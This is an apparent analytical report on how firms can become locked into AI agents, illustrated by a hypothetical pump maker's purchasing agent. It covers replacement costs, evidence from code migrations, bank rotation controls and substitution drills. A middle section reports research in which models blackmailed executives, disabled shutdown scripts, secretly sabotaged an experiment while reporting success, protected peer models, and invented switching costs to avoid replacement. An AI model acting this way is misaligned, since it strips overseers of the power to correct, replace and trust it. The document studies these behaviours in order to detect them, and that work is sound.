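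Some of the best evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced the system and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the centres began using the AI.

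*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI system but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. The pump maker, with one buyer left, may be close to this point. However, lost human skill mostly protects AI agents in general rather than the incumbent in particular. A rival agent that could start work tomorrow would face no extra obstacle, but if it needed three months of preparation, the firm would have to rely on the incumbent in the meantime.

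### Deployments that outlast the rest

Even if agents and staff never changed, a firm could gradually accumulate agents that are hard to remove, because it replaces the others more often. Suppose a company has 100 AI deployments, of which 50 are hard to remove and 50 are easy. Each year it replaces 10% of the hard ones and 40% of the easy ones, and half of the new deployments are hard to remove and half are easy.

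In the first year, the company replaces 5 hard deployments and 20 easy ones. The 25 new ones divide equally, so on average it now has 57.5 hard deployments and 42.5 easy ones. If *h* is the hard share in one year, the share in the next year is

0.75 × *h* + 0.20

The share of hard deployments reaches about 73% after five years and 78% after ten, and it settles at 80%. At that level, the company replaces 8 hard and 8 easy deployments each year, the same number it adds of each kind.

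Nobody in this example prefers deployments that are hard to remove. The company's overall replacement rate falls from 25% to 16% a year, which its managers might take as a sign that its agents are getting better. They could be right if the long-lasting deployments survive because they work well. To find out, the company would have to test whether a successor with the same records and tools could perform as well.

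The rates here are invented, and real ones would vary. But if a firm keeps replacing one kind of deployment less often than another, its mix of deployments will shift towards that kind.

### Path dependence and its critics

Economists call an outcome path dependent when early events keep shaping it long after the reasons for those events have gone. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying machines that used it.

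Brian Arthur's 1989 model shows how an inferior technology can become entrenched without anyone intending it. Suppose agent A is worth $50,000 a year to a department, plus $10,000 for every other department that already uses it, because they share notes and connections. Agent B is worth $70,000, plus $10,000 for every other department that already uses B. If three departments happened to choose A before B came on the market, A is worth $80,000 to the fourth department and B only $70,000. The fourth department chooses A, and so does every later one, although every department would be better off if they had all chosen B.

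In the survival calculation, by contrast, early accidents don't decide the result. A company that started with only 10 hard deployments out of 100 would still end up with 80.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that economists had rarely shown costly lock-in to an inferior choice. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. Some of the evidence in its favour came from August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, and a 1956 government test found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that keeping an older technology is a mistake only if people could have known about a better option and chosen it at the time.

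This standard is useful for AI agents. Under it, the pump maker made a costly mistake only if it could have kept R lower at a reasonable cost, for example by spending $50,000 on explanatory notes that would have lowered R by $500,000. No source here measures how often firms make this mistake with AI agents.

Definitions of lock-in also vary. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves the term for cases where a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. By that definition, the pump maker is not locked in, because it can leave at a cost of $2 million.

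### When models face replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known tests of how models react to replacement. Each of 16 models played an agent that read a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement.

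In one version, the model also had the goal of promoting American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the company said its successor would have the same priorities and perform better. The table shows how often four of the models attempted blackmail.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement alone |
|---|---|---|
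| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model attempted blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals. In a separate test, every model leaked confidential documents in some runs when the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal, even with a guarantee that it would not be replaced. A model can therefore act against its principal without trying to save itself. The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that it resisted replacement mainly when replacement threatened its goal.

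A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the models' behaviour to what criminal law calls a guilty mind. It claims that the threat of replacement best explains what the models did, but not that they have "true" intentions. In the same sense, an agent would be entrenching itself intentionally if the best explanation for its behaviour were the effect on its own chances of staying.

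Some apparent resistance to shutdown has simpler explanations. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown, but in only 7 of 100 when it was. Much of its resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it had little practice at behaving well as an agent with tools.

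Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests, including one for blackmail. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values lowered it to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

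The advice training also improved the model's overall behaviour in a broader audit, whereas training on close copies of the test did not improve behaviour in such audits. A model with a low blackmail rate may therefore have learned only not to blackmail, so the rate is weak evidence of whether the model would write notes that only it could use.

### Results from 2026

More ordinary scenarios have produced less misbehaviour. Elstner, summarizing research with Hopman and others, reports almost no scheming in four realistic settings where agents could protect themselves or gain resources. The only exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed 3% of the time in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence could raise the rates sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did.

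Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that raising the threat to an agent's existence did not clearly change how often it broke the rules. Whether a shortcut was useful mattered more. Even with permission to take it, agents took a useless shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often than a useful one. In most violations, the agent had tried the official procedure first. When that procedure was blocked, two Gemini models broke the rules in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks that had caused the most trouble. Either a reminder to report the obstacle or an approved way of reporting it lowered this to 4.

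Other studies deliberately looked for serious failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put each agent in a simulated AI project that it had supposedly worked on for two months. The agent had objected to an experiment, and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In one run, the model found a weakness in the training software and used it to disable the experiment while reporting success. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. Nobody had threatened to replace the agent, so the result shows that an agent may use its knowledge of a system against its principal for reasons other than survival.

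Models may also protect others. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another AI model, for example by disabling shutdown processes. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found no significant difference between how models treated an AI facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. The behavior therefore looks more like a general tendency to protect colleagues from removal than loyalty to other AIs.

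### Has anyone tested for entrenchment itself?

These experiments all test whether an agent resists a decision to replace it, not whether it makes itself hard to replace. An agent could spend two years writing notes that no successor can use and still accept shutdown without resistance.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of risks, mentions that a model might create "conditions that necessitate its own continued use". But the warning signs it lists for this category are a model copying itself, sabotaging a successor and making a successor look inferior. A firm that watched only for those signs would not notice unusable notes.

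The closest test concerns how models describe the downsides of replacing an AI system. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 comparisons between an installed AI system and a slightly better candidate. Each model judged every comparison twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The paper counted a model as biased if it recommended keeping the installed system when playing that system but replacing it when playing the candidate.

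Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of comparisons. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Biased models often invented switching costs or operational risks when they were the installed system, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when they were the candidate. In effect, they gave a higher estimate of R when a high R favored them.

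Some caution about switching is reasonable. Models acting as neutral judges also tended to keep the installed system when the candidate was only slightly better. But the judges generally agreed more with the candidate than with the installed system, which suggests that most of the bias came from defending the installed system.

A low score does not always show good judgement either. In a later test with real performance figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by weaker models. An agent that accepts replacement too readily could give the pump maker bad advice, as could one that resists it.

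Migliarini and colleagues measured claims about switching costs, but entrenchment requires an agent to create actual switching costs. The hidden-notes task that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used comes closer, but they didn't measure how well a different agent could do the job afterwards.

### How to tell accident from intent

An agent's own explanation is weak evidence of its motives. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b, in 79 episodes where it resisted. In 35 of them, the reasoning was mainly about the model's own survival, but the model told the person so in only 17 of those. A firm can learn more by changing the agent's situation and watching what it does.

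| What the firm can observe | If the cause is accidental | If the agent is protecting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written after the firm announces a replacement | As good as before, or better | Harder for a successor to use |
| Effect of giving credit for clear documentation | Notes improve generally | Notes improve mainly where someone checks them |
| Estimates of R when the agent plays incumbent, then successor | About the same | Higher as the incumbent |
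| Response when an ordinary tool faces removal | Equally protective of the tool | More protective of itself |
| Effect of offering the agent a smaller role instead of deletion | Little change | Less obstruction |

The last two comparisons draw on experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Agents broke the rules in 64% of episodes to protect an ordinary tool from a cost cut, and in 51% to protect themselves from one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results give no sign that these agents put themselves first.

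The most direct test is to tell agents that they will be replaced, but it needs a control group, because any agent might write differently when it expects someone else to read its notes. Suppose a company has forty similar purchasing agents. It tells twenty, chosen at random, that a successor will use their notes and that the twenty agents will then be shut down. It tells the other twenty that a new team will use their notes but that these agents will keep working. A successor then uses each set of notes to answer 100 questions.

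If the successor gets 80 right with the second group's notes and 60 with the first group's, the threat of shutdown has probably made the notes worse. If it gets 60 with both, the notes are poor for some other reason, such as a lack of reward for clarity. Equal scores would not rule out self-protection, since an agent might write obscure notes whether or not it faces shutdown, or might recognize the test. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested.

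The right remedy depends on why an agent resists. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted role, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was likely to continue without the agent, agents resisted and cited the task about half as often, while resistance in which they cited their own fate did not change. A firm should therefore show an agent a reliable fallback if it resists out of concern for the work, and could offer it a restricted role if it is protecting itself.

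The cause also affects when the firm should announce a replacement. Early notice gives an agent whose notes are poor by accident time to improve them, but it gives an agent that is protecting itself time to make them worse. The pump maker doesn't know which kind of agent it has, so it should copy the notes, scripts and original records before it tells the agent about the replacement.

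## Does AI make replacement costs rise or fall over time?

The pump maker's $2 million estimate covers only the current replacement cost, R. AI agents could lower R by doing much of the work of moving to a new system. They could also raise it by producing scripts, notes and habits faster than anyone can check them. Much depends on how easily the firm can tell whether a replacement works.

### The case that switching gets cheaper

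Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that customers stay with a bank, payroll system or customer database mostly because leaving is a hassle. Switching means transferring old records, updating recurring payments, redoing the settings and telling everyone affected. Each step is easy to check, for example by seeing whether a payment went through, and Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take over work of this kind. An agent could match the old system's data fields to the new one's, test the connections and run both systems until the new one was stable. As the price of agents' work falls, the cost of switching would approach zero.

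*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) gives an older example of lock-in that this argument would cover. Customers of the database company Oracle wrote their business rules in PL/SQL, a language other databases couldn't run, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting decades of code. An agent could now do much of that rewriting.

Catalini and colleagues allow two exceptions: information that a customer can't export, and other people who refuse to move. The first matters a lot to the pump maker. Of its $2 million replacement cost, $0.8 million is for rebuilding connections and running two agents side by side, which is mostly the kind of labour they describe. If AI cut that by 80%, R would fall to about $1.4 million. The other $1.2 million would remain, because it comes from what a successor wouldn't know about the firm's suppliers.

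Some of that knowledge is easier to recover from an AI incumbent, because the firm can question it at length. The firm can also give each of ten copies of the successor a different selection of the old notes, run the copies on last year's orders and see which notes help. A firm that has kept good records can usually move even the knowledge stored in a model's weights.

### Savings and errors in real migrations

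Most of the measurements concern software. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) counts a migration as successful only if AI saves at least half the total time, including review and rollout. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations by three developers, who estimated that they saved about half the time. The model generated 74% of the 595 code changes.

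Other companies report larger savings. The table includes two cases from Gergely in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, as well as the conversion of Bun, a programming tool, from the Zig language to Rust. The figures for Bun come from Anthropic, which employs Bun's author, Jarred Sumner, and from The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

| Project | With AI | Without AI | Who estimated the cost without AI |
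|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 39 migrations | 12 months | Twice as long | The developers |
| Airbnb: 3,500 test files | Six weeks | 1.5 years of engineering | Airbnb |
| Asana: over 3,000 test files | Two weeks and $12,000 in computing | $6 million | Asana |
| Bun: about a million lines | 11 days and $165,000 in computing | About a year for a team | Sumner |

The weakest part is the estimated cost of doing the work without AI. Asana multiplied a generous time per file by the number of files and an hourly wage, without accounting for how much faster people get with practice. Gergely thinks the result is probably too high, though he finds the two weeks credible.

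Migrated software can also contain errors that tests miss. Bun's new version passed all of its existing tests, but 19 faults appeared after the team adopted it. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) checked for such errors more strictly. It had eight models move 20 open-source projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system, in 520 attempts. Only 88 attempts completed the migration and passed every fixed test. Six AI verifiers then searched each of those for differences from the original and found some in 60, leaving 28 clean migrations, or 5.4% of all attempts.

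That standard is demanding, since one wrong result among thousands counted as failure. Of the 340 attempts that had actually replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests. These agents also worked alone, whereas Sumner monitored the Bun agents and corrected their process. Current agents can therefore do most of a migration cheaply, but a firm that can't tolerate small errors still has to find them.

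None of these projects moved an agent's supplier notes or its authority to place orders. They support the argument that migration labour is getting cheaper, but they provide little evidence about the $1.2 million.

### Why costs might rise instead

Catalini and colleagues also make much of the opposing argument. They expect the cost of producing work to keep falling, while the cost of checking it continues to depend on human time and experience. Using one AI system to check another may not solve this problem, because similar models can miss the same errors.

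*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.19 per migration. At that price, an agent could rewrite all sixty of the pump maker's scripts for about $250. If a buyer then checked each script against 20 old price lists, at ten minutes a list, the checking would take 200 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $10,000, about forty times as much as the rewriting.

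The best evidence that checking limits the pace comes from the financial data company Bloomberg. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in which AI produced 2,333 proposed changes for other teams to review. The teams adopted 729 of them, which by the project's own estimate would have taken well over a thousand days of manual work. They made no decision on most of the rest. The AI produced its proposals in a few bursts, but teams adopted them at a steady pace.

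Teams adopted 34% of the changes in one campaign and 11% in the other. In the first, Bloomberg could compile and test each change before anyone saw it. In the second, some errors appeared only when a team put the software into use, so the team bore the risk. Corchero and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, though the campaigns also differed in other ways. Low priority also reduced adoption, since neither migration had a deadline.

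Google had a similar experience when it moved 5,359 test files to a new framework in three months. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers accepted about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged, but that human review was the main bottleneck. Companies can reduce this delay by approving low-risk changes automatically, as Wix Engineering says it does. It says 60% of its migrations now finish within two weeks.

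Replacing a purchasing agent is more like Bloomberg's second campaign. When a firm replaces a script, it can run the old and new versions on the same price list, and a buyer only has to check where the results differ. But when a new agent chooses a foundry, the firm can't judge that choice by whether the old agent would have made it too. If the foundry's castings crack, the firm may not find out until six months later.

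Meanwhile, agents keep adding to what needs checking, as Codex did with its million lines of code at OpenAI. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) found that large companies once treated models as easy to swap, but became more hesitant to switch as they built multi-step agents. Each step depends on earlier ones, so changing the model can cause problems throughout. One technology leader said that changing models "can take a lot of engineering time" because every prompt suited OpenAI's models. But the survey also found that companies were relying less on fine-tuned models and more on prompts, which are easier to move to another model.

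### A simple model of unrecorded knowledge

Some of these forces add to R and others reduce it, so R need not grow forever. Let *K* be the number of useful facts and rules that the incumbent relies on and that a successor couldn't find in the firm's records. Each month the incumbent picks up *u* more, while a share *d* of the existing stock goes out of date or gets written down. Next month's stock is

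(1 − *d*) × *K* + *u*

The stock settles at *u*/*d*, where the losses, *d* × *K*, equal the gains, *u*. If the pump maker's agent picks up 10 items and loses 5% of its stock each month, *K* settles at 200. Starting from zero, it reaches about 142 after two years and 191 after five.

Reconstructing this knowledge would cost the firm *K* × *c*, where *c* is the cost of reconstructing one item. If *c* is $8,500, reconstructing two years' accumulation would cost about $1.2 million, which matches the firm's estimate for early mistakes. The table shows where that cost would eventually settle under different invented assumptions.

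| Assumption | Items gained per month | Monthly loss | *K* settles at | Cost per item | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5% | 200 | $8,500 | $1.7 million |
| Better documentation | 10 | 10% | 100 | $8,500 | $0.85 million |
| Agent takes on twice the work | 20 | 5% | 400 | $8,500 | $3.4 million |
| Twice the work, cheaper reconstruction | 20 | 5% | 400 | $2,000 | $0.8 million |

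AI can change all three quantities. An agent that takes on more work raises *u*, one that documents its work well raises *d*, and one that can work out a supplier's habits from old orders lowers *c*. Optimists and pessimists about lock-in mostly disagree about which of these will change fastest.

*K* grows without limit only if *d* is zero or *u* keeps growing. If *u* rises by 2% a month, *K* eventually does too, and the total cost stays level only if reconstruction gets cheaper at about the same rate. An average value of *d* can also hide items that never go out of date and are never written down. If one new item in ten is like this, these items pile up at 12 a year for as long as the agent stays.

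The model treats every item as separate, but real knowledge is often connected. A successor may need to know the firm's approval rules before it can understand a note about an exception, so *c* could rise as *K* grows. Nobody appears to have measured *u* or *d* for a working AI agent.

### Two ceilings on replacement cost

Even if *K* keeps growing, R can't exceed the cost of the cheaper of two alternatives to reconstructing everything the incumbent knew. The firm could build a new purchasing operation from scratch, asking all 400 suppliers for their terms again, or it could give up the activity, for example by paying a buying service to do it. With 400 unrecorded items at $8,500 each, plus the $0.8 million for connections and parallel running, replacing the agent in the ordinary way would cost $4.2 million. If starting again would cost $2.2 million in total, R is $2.2 million.

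AI can greatly lower the first ceiling. Anthropic says that moving a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million and take about four years, while moving Bun cost $165,000 in computing. The older figure describes a generic project and Anthropic sells the tool, so the comparison probably overstates AI's savings. But rebuilding is now cheap enough that some developers are willing to throw away a full attempt. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, converted all of another program, discarded the result, improved the instructions and started again. He kept the third attempt because it was good enough.

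Rebuilding is cheap only if the firm can recognize a correct result. Anthropic advises developers to begin with a "judge", a set of tests that works equally well on the old and new versions, and to check that it fails on deliberately broken code. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner credits Bun's existing suite of a million assertions, which didn't depend on the programming language. Krieger had no such suite, so he compared the new program's output with the old one's. If the pump maker's incumbent wrote all the tests and has already been shut down, the firm can neither rely on those tests nor compare the replacement's output with the incumbent's.

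The price of rebuilding also leaves out the time spent without a working system. The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, partly because it couldn't interrupt a war to do so. Staff time can also run out. A firm might be able to afford to rebuild any one of its agents, but if a provider withdrew the model behind fifty of them, the same few people would have to check all the replacements at once.

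The second ceiling does little to limit the cost when the activity is essential. A firm can drop an AI system that writes its newsletter, but a pump maker can't stop buying parts. If no buying service would take over the work, giving it up would mean closing the company. For a hospital or an electricity grid, the ceiling would be even higher, and people outside the organization would bear most of the loss.

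Even with a ceiling on replacement costs, an organization could still keep a bad agent. If the ceiling is $2.2 million, the incumbent could fall short of its rival by about $730,000 a year for three years before the total shortfall exceeded the cost of replacing it.

### How many firms could switch?

Many companies already use several models, which might suggest that they can switch easily. A chart in Messer's article shows the share of companies running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. The figures come from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that invests in OpenAI. The executives were not a random sample, and the survey counted models that a company was only testing.

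A company that uses three models can't necessarily replace one with another. The firm's 2025 survey found that companies bought from several providers mainly because different models suited different tasks. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 executives, conducted with Oxford Economics. About 73% used at least two AI vendors, mainly because different parts of the organization had made separate choices, and deliberately spreading risk ranked last among the reasons.

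Executives give very different answers about how hard it would be to leave:

- In IBM's survey, 71% said that switching their main vendor or model would be difficult. Only 9% said they had an excellent understanding of what they depended on.
- In a survey of 542 American executives by the software company Zapier, 89% thought they could switch vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, business operations, also reports that only 6% could stop using their main vendor without interruption.

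Both companies sell products meant to make switching easier, so both benefit if customers worry about lock-in. The answers don't strictly conflict, since a switch could take four weeks and still be difficult.

People who had tried to switch were less optimistic. Two-thirds of Zapier's respondents had attempted a migration, and 58% of those said it had failed or taken much more effort than they expected. In IBM's survey, 75% of those who had switched or tried to in the past two years found it difficult. These are recollections rather than measured costs, but they suggest that a firm's untested estimate of R is probably too low.

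## Do rotation, required absence and substitution drills keep agents replaceable?

A firm can test its estimate of R by having someone else do the incumbent's job for a while. Banks have long done this with people, mainly to catch fraud, and some of what they have learned applies to AI agents.

### Two weeks away from the job

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) asks American banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It states that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence. A trader hiding a loss, for example, may have to enter a new false trade each time an old one comes due. Absent employees may not work remotely, a colleague must process their daily work, and the absence should last until all pending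 transactions have cleared.

Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorized trades lost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008, took no holiday. According to The CFO's *Trade secrets*, the human resources department asked about this, but he deflected the question.

A required absence might have exposed Kerviel, though this is far from certain. *SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice* describes a colleague who apparently entered fictitious offsetting trades for him and could perhaps have continued while he was away. Société Générale's inspectors also found that staff usually followed procedures but did not systematically check anything beyond them. A stand-in who worked that way could have processed Kerviel's trades for two weeks and noticed nothing. The Federal Reserve warns against relying on any single control.

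For the pump maker, a required absence would mean suspending the agent's permissions and any scripts that run without it while another agent or the remaining buyer does the purchasing. If castings take ten weeks from order to final invoice, a two-week absence would be too short for pending orders to clear. During a longer absence, the stand-in might receive two $45,000 invoices that were clearly for one $90,000 order.

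### Rotating loan officers and auditors

The best evidence on rotation comes from a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month, so a bad rating reflected badly on the officer's own recommendation.

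The bank recommended that no officer keep the same borrower for more than three years. A relationship that reached its 34th month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months. This let Hertzberg and colleagues track how officers' ratings changed as a handover approached. They compared each rating with those other banks gave the same firm at the same time, so that changes in the firm would not distort the result.

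At the end of the second year, the officers' ratings added almost nothing to what other banks knew. Firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest grade. At the end of the third year, when a handover was due, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The ratings became more informative even among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so expecting a handover was enough to improve them.

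Officers had good reason to hide a borrower's problems, and then to admit them before a successor exposed them. Downgrading a borrower in the third year left an officer managing 15% fewer firms, but the damage was two to four times as great if the successor exposed the problem. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had established reputations.

An AI agent has no career to protect, so the threat of being replaced may not make its reports more honest. Its successor's reports could still help. New officers at the bank suffered no career damage from reporting bad news in their first six months. Similarly, a new purchasing agent has no past orders of its own to defend.

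Officers also knew roughly when a handover would come, and many of their ratings were poor until then. A firm that tests its agent every January could similarly end up with records that are good in December but bad in June. Unannounced tests on varying dates would work better.

Rotation also has drawbacks. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a departing officer takes knowledge of the borrower that is hard to pass on, and they could not tell whether three years was the best interval between rotations. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that if nobody can verify what each officer did, both the old and the new officer may put in less effort, because the bank can't tell which of them is to blame for a bad loan. They found in loan data that rotation sometimes hurts performance. The pump maker can reduce the uncertainty about blame by keeping a dated record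 of which agent made each decision.

Evidence on auditors is mixed too. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, while American rules require them to change only the partner in charge. In a laboratory experiment published in 2001, Dopuch, King and Schwartz found that compulsory rotation made people playing auditors less willing to issue reports biased towards their client. But in Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that audit quality was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new auditor may be more independent but knows less about the company.

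### Failure tests and exit plans

Engineers test whether a system can work without one of its parts by switching that part off. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off randomly chosen servers in the live service, during working hours so that engineers are there to fix whatever breaks. Engineers who expect such failures at any time have a strong reason to build services that keep running when a server fails.

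Replacing an agent is harder than replacing a server, because a spare server is identical to the original and starts at once. But the pump maker could switch its agent off for an afternoon, without warning, to find out whether anyone else can place an urgent order.

Financial regulators require plans for losing a whole supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022), banks and other financial firms must be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business. Their exit plans must identify alternatives and be "sufficiently tested". In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its *Business continuity and exit plans* says that, for each important outsourcing contract, firms should have a tested plan for leaving by choice and another for leaving in a crisis, such as the supplier's bankruptcy.

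It is unclear how often firms rehearse these plans, and no public figures appear to show how many have moved work to another supplier as a test. The PRA asks firms to test "as far as possible" (quoted by Codekeeper), a requirement that a tabletop discussion could meet. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, many firms cannot show that their service would survive the move, and lawyers often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

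Codekeeper sells a narrower test, which checks whether a stored copy of a supplier's software can be rebuilt. The test is better than an untested plan, but a bank could pass it and still have nobody who knows how to run the software.

### A substitution drill, step by step

A substitution drill is a planned trial in which a successor does the incumbent's work for a set time. The pump maker could run one as follows:

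1. Copy the notes, scripts, orders and correspondence before telling the incumbent about the drill.
2. Give a successor only the official records, meaning those the firm controls and would still have if the incumbent disappeared. The successor can't question the incumbent or read its private memory.
3. Replay last year's orders in sequence, hiding everything that happened after each one.
4. Let the successor do some real work, such as buying from 20 of the 400 suppliers, with the human buyer approving every order.
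5. Measure how far the successor falls short of the incumbent and how long it takes to catch up.
6. Trace each mistake to a missing, wrong or ambiguous record, and correct the record.
7. Repeat the drill with a fresh successor. The old one would do better the second time anyway, because it has already seen the work.

No company appears to have published the results of a rotation, required absence or substitution drill with an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on handovers, which suggest several ways to design such drills.

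A firm choosing a successor to an agent should try more than one model, because it is hard to predict which will work well with inherited material. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a package of skills that was developed on one model and given unchanged to others. On retail customer-service tasks, the smallest model gained 13.4 points, while three larger ones showed no measurable gain.

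A drill that quizzes the successor about suppliers is easier to run than one that has it place orders, but the results may be too optimistic. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) found that agents used stored facts less accurately when a task depended on them than when asked for them directly. Most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing information.

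The drill should also include some orders that need no change. Of the 181 handovers that KC and Budathoki studied, 61 began with code that was already correct, and the successor could fail by breaking it.

**Measuring the shortfall.** A pass rate can miss the drop in performance caused by a handover. Liu found that weaker models rarely finished a puzzle, whether they worked from an inherited note or remembered every earlier round, so only their partial scores clearly showed the drop. The pump maker should therefore count late parts, missed discounts and hours of the buyer's time, as well as completed orders.

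A poor result could also mean that the successor is bad at purchasing, even if the records are good. To find out, the pump maker could use Goyal and Ray's comparison by having the successor write its own notes from last year's orders and checking whether it does better with those than with the inherited ones.

The firm can't count on each new agent to fill the gaps in its predecessor's notes. In Liu's chains of agents, when a note by one of the two strongest models left out a rule, the next agent restored it only about 15% of the time. Agents usually didn't correct wrong statements either. The firm should correct the notes using the original orders and emails.

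### How much output would a switch cost?

Suppose the successor starts at 60% of the incumbent's output and closes the gap evenly over eight weeks. Its shortfall falls from 40% to zero, so it averages 20%, and the total loss is

½ × 40% × 8 weeks = 1.6 weeks of output

A firm that ran the whole drill on real work would lose that output during the drill. If it used replayed orders instead, it would pay only for computing and staff time.

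The firm then corrects its records and tries again. If a fresh successor now starts at 80% and catches up in four weeks, both the initial gap and the recovery time have halved, so the loss falls by three-quarters, to 0.4 weeks.

A successor may also never fully catch up. The last row of the table shows a successor that improves at the same rate as in the first drill but stops at 90%.

| Successor's progress | Output lost in the first 2 weeks | Output lost in the first 8 weeks | Output lost in a year |
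|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 60%, reaches 100% after 8 weeks | 0.7 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Starts at 80%, reaches 100% after 4 weeks | 0.3 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 0.4 weeks |
| Starts at 60%, reaches 90% after 6 weeks and stops | 0.7 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 6.1 weeks |

The first and last cases look identical after two weeks, so a firm that ended its drill then and assumed steady progress could underestimate a year's loss by almost three-quarters.

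### Rules that weaken and habits that survive

A handover can preserve a fact but lose the rule that depends on it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which a requirement, such as a security approval, had not yet been met. One agent correctly identified the problem, and a second had to act on a written handover.

The second agent never took the forbidden action when the handover copied the requirement in full, but took it 61% of the time when the handover left the problem for someone else to resolve. One handover described the missing approval as a formality, and the agent went ahead. A note saying that managers nearly always approve larger orders could weaken the pump maker's $50,000 limit in the same way.

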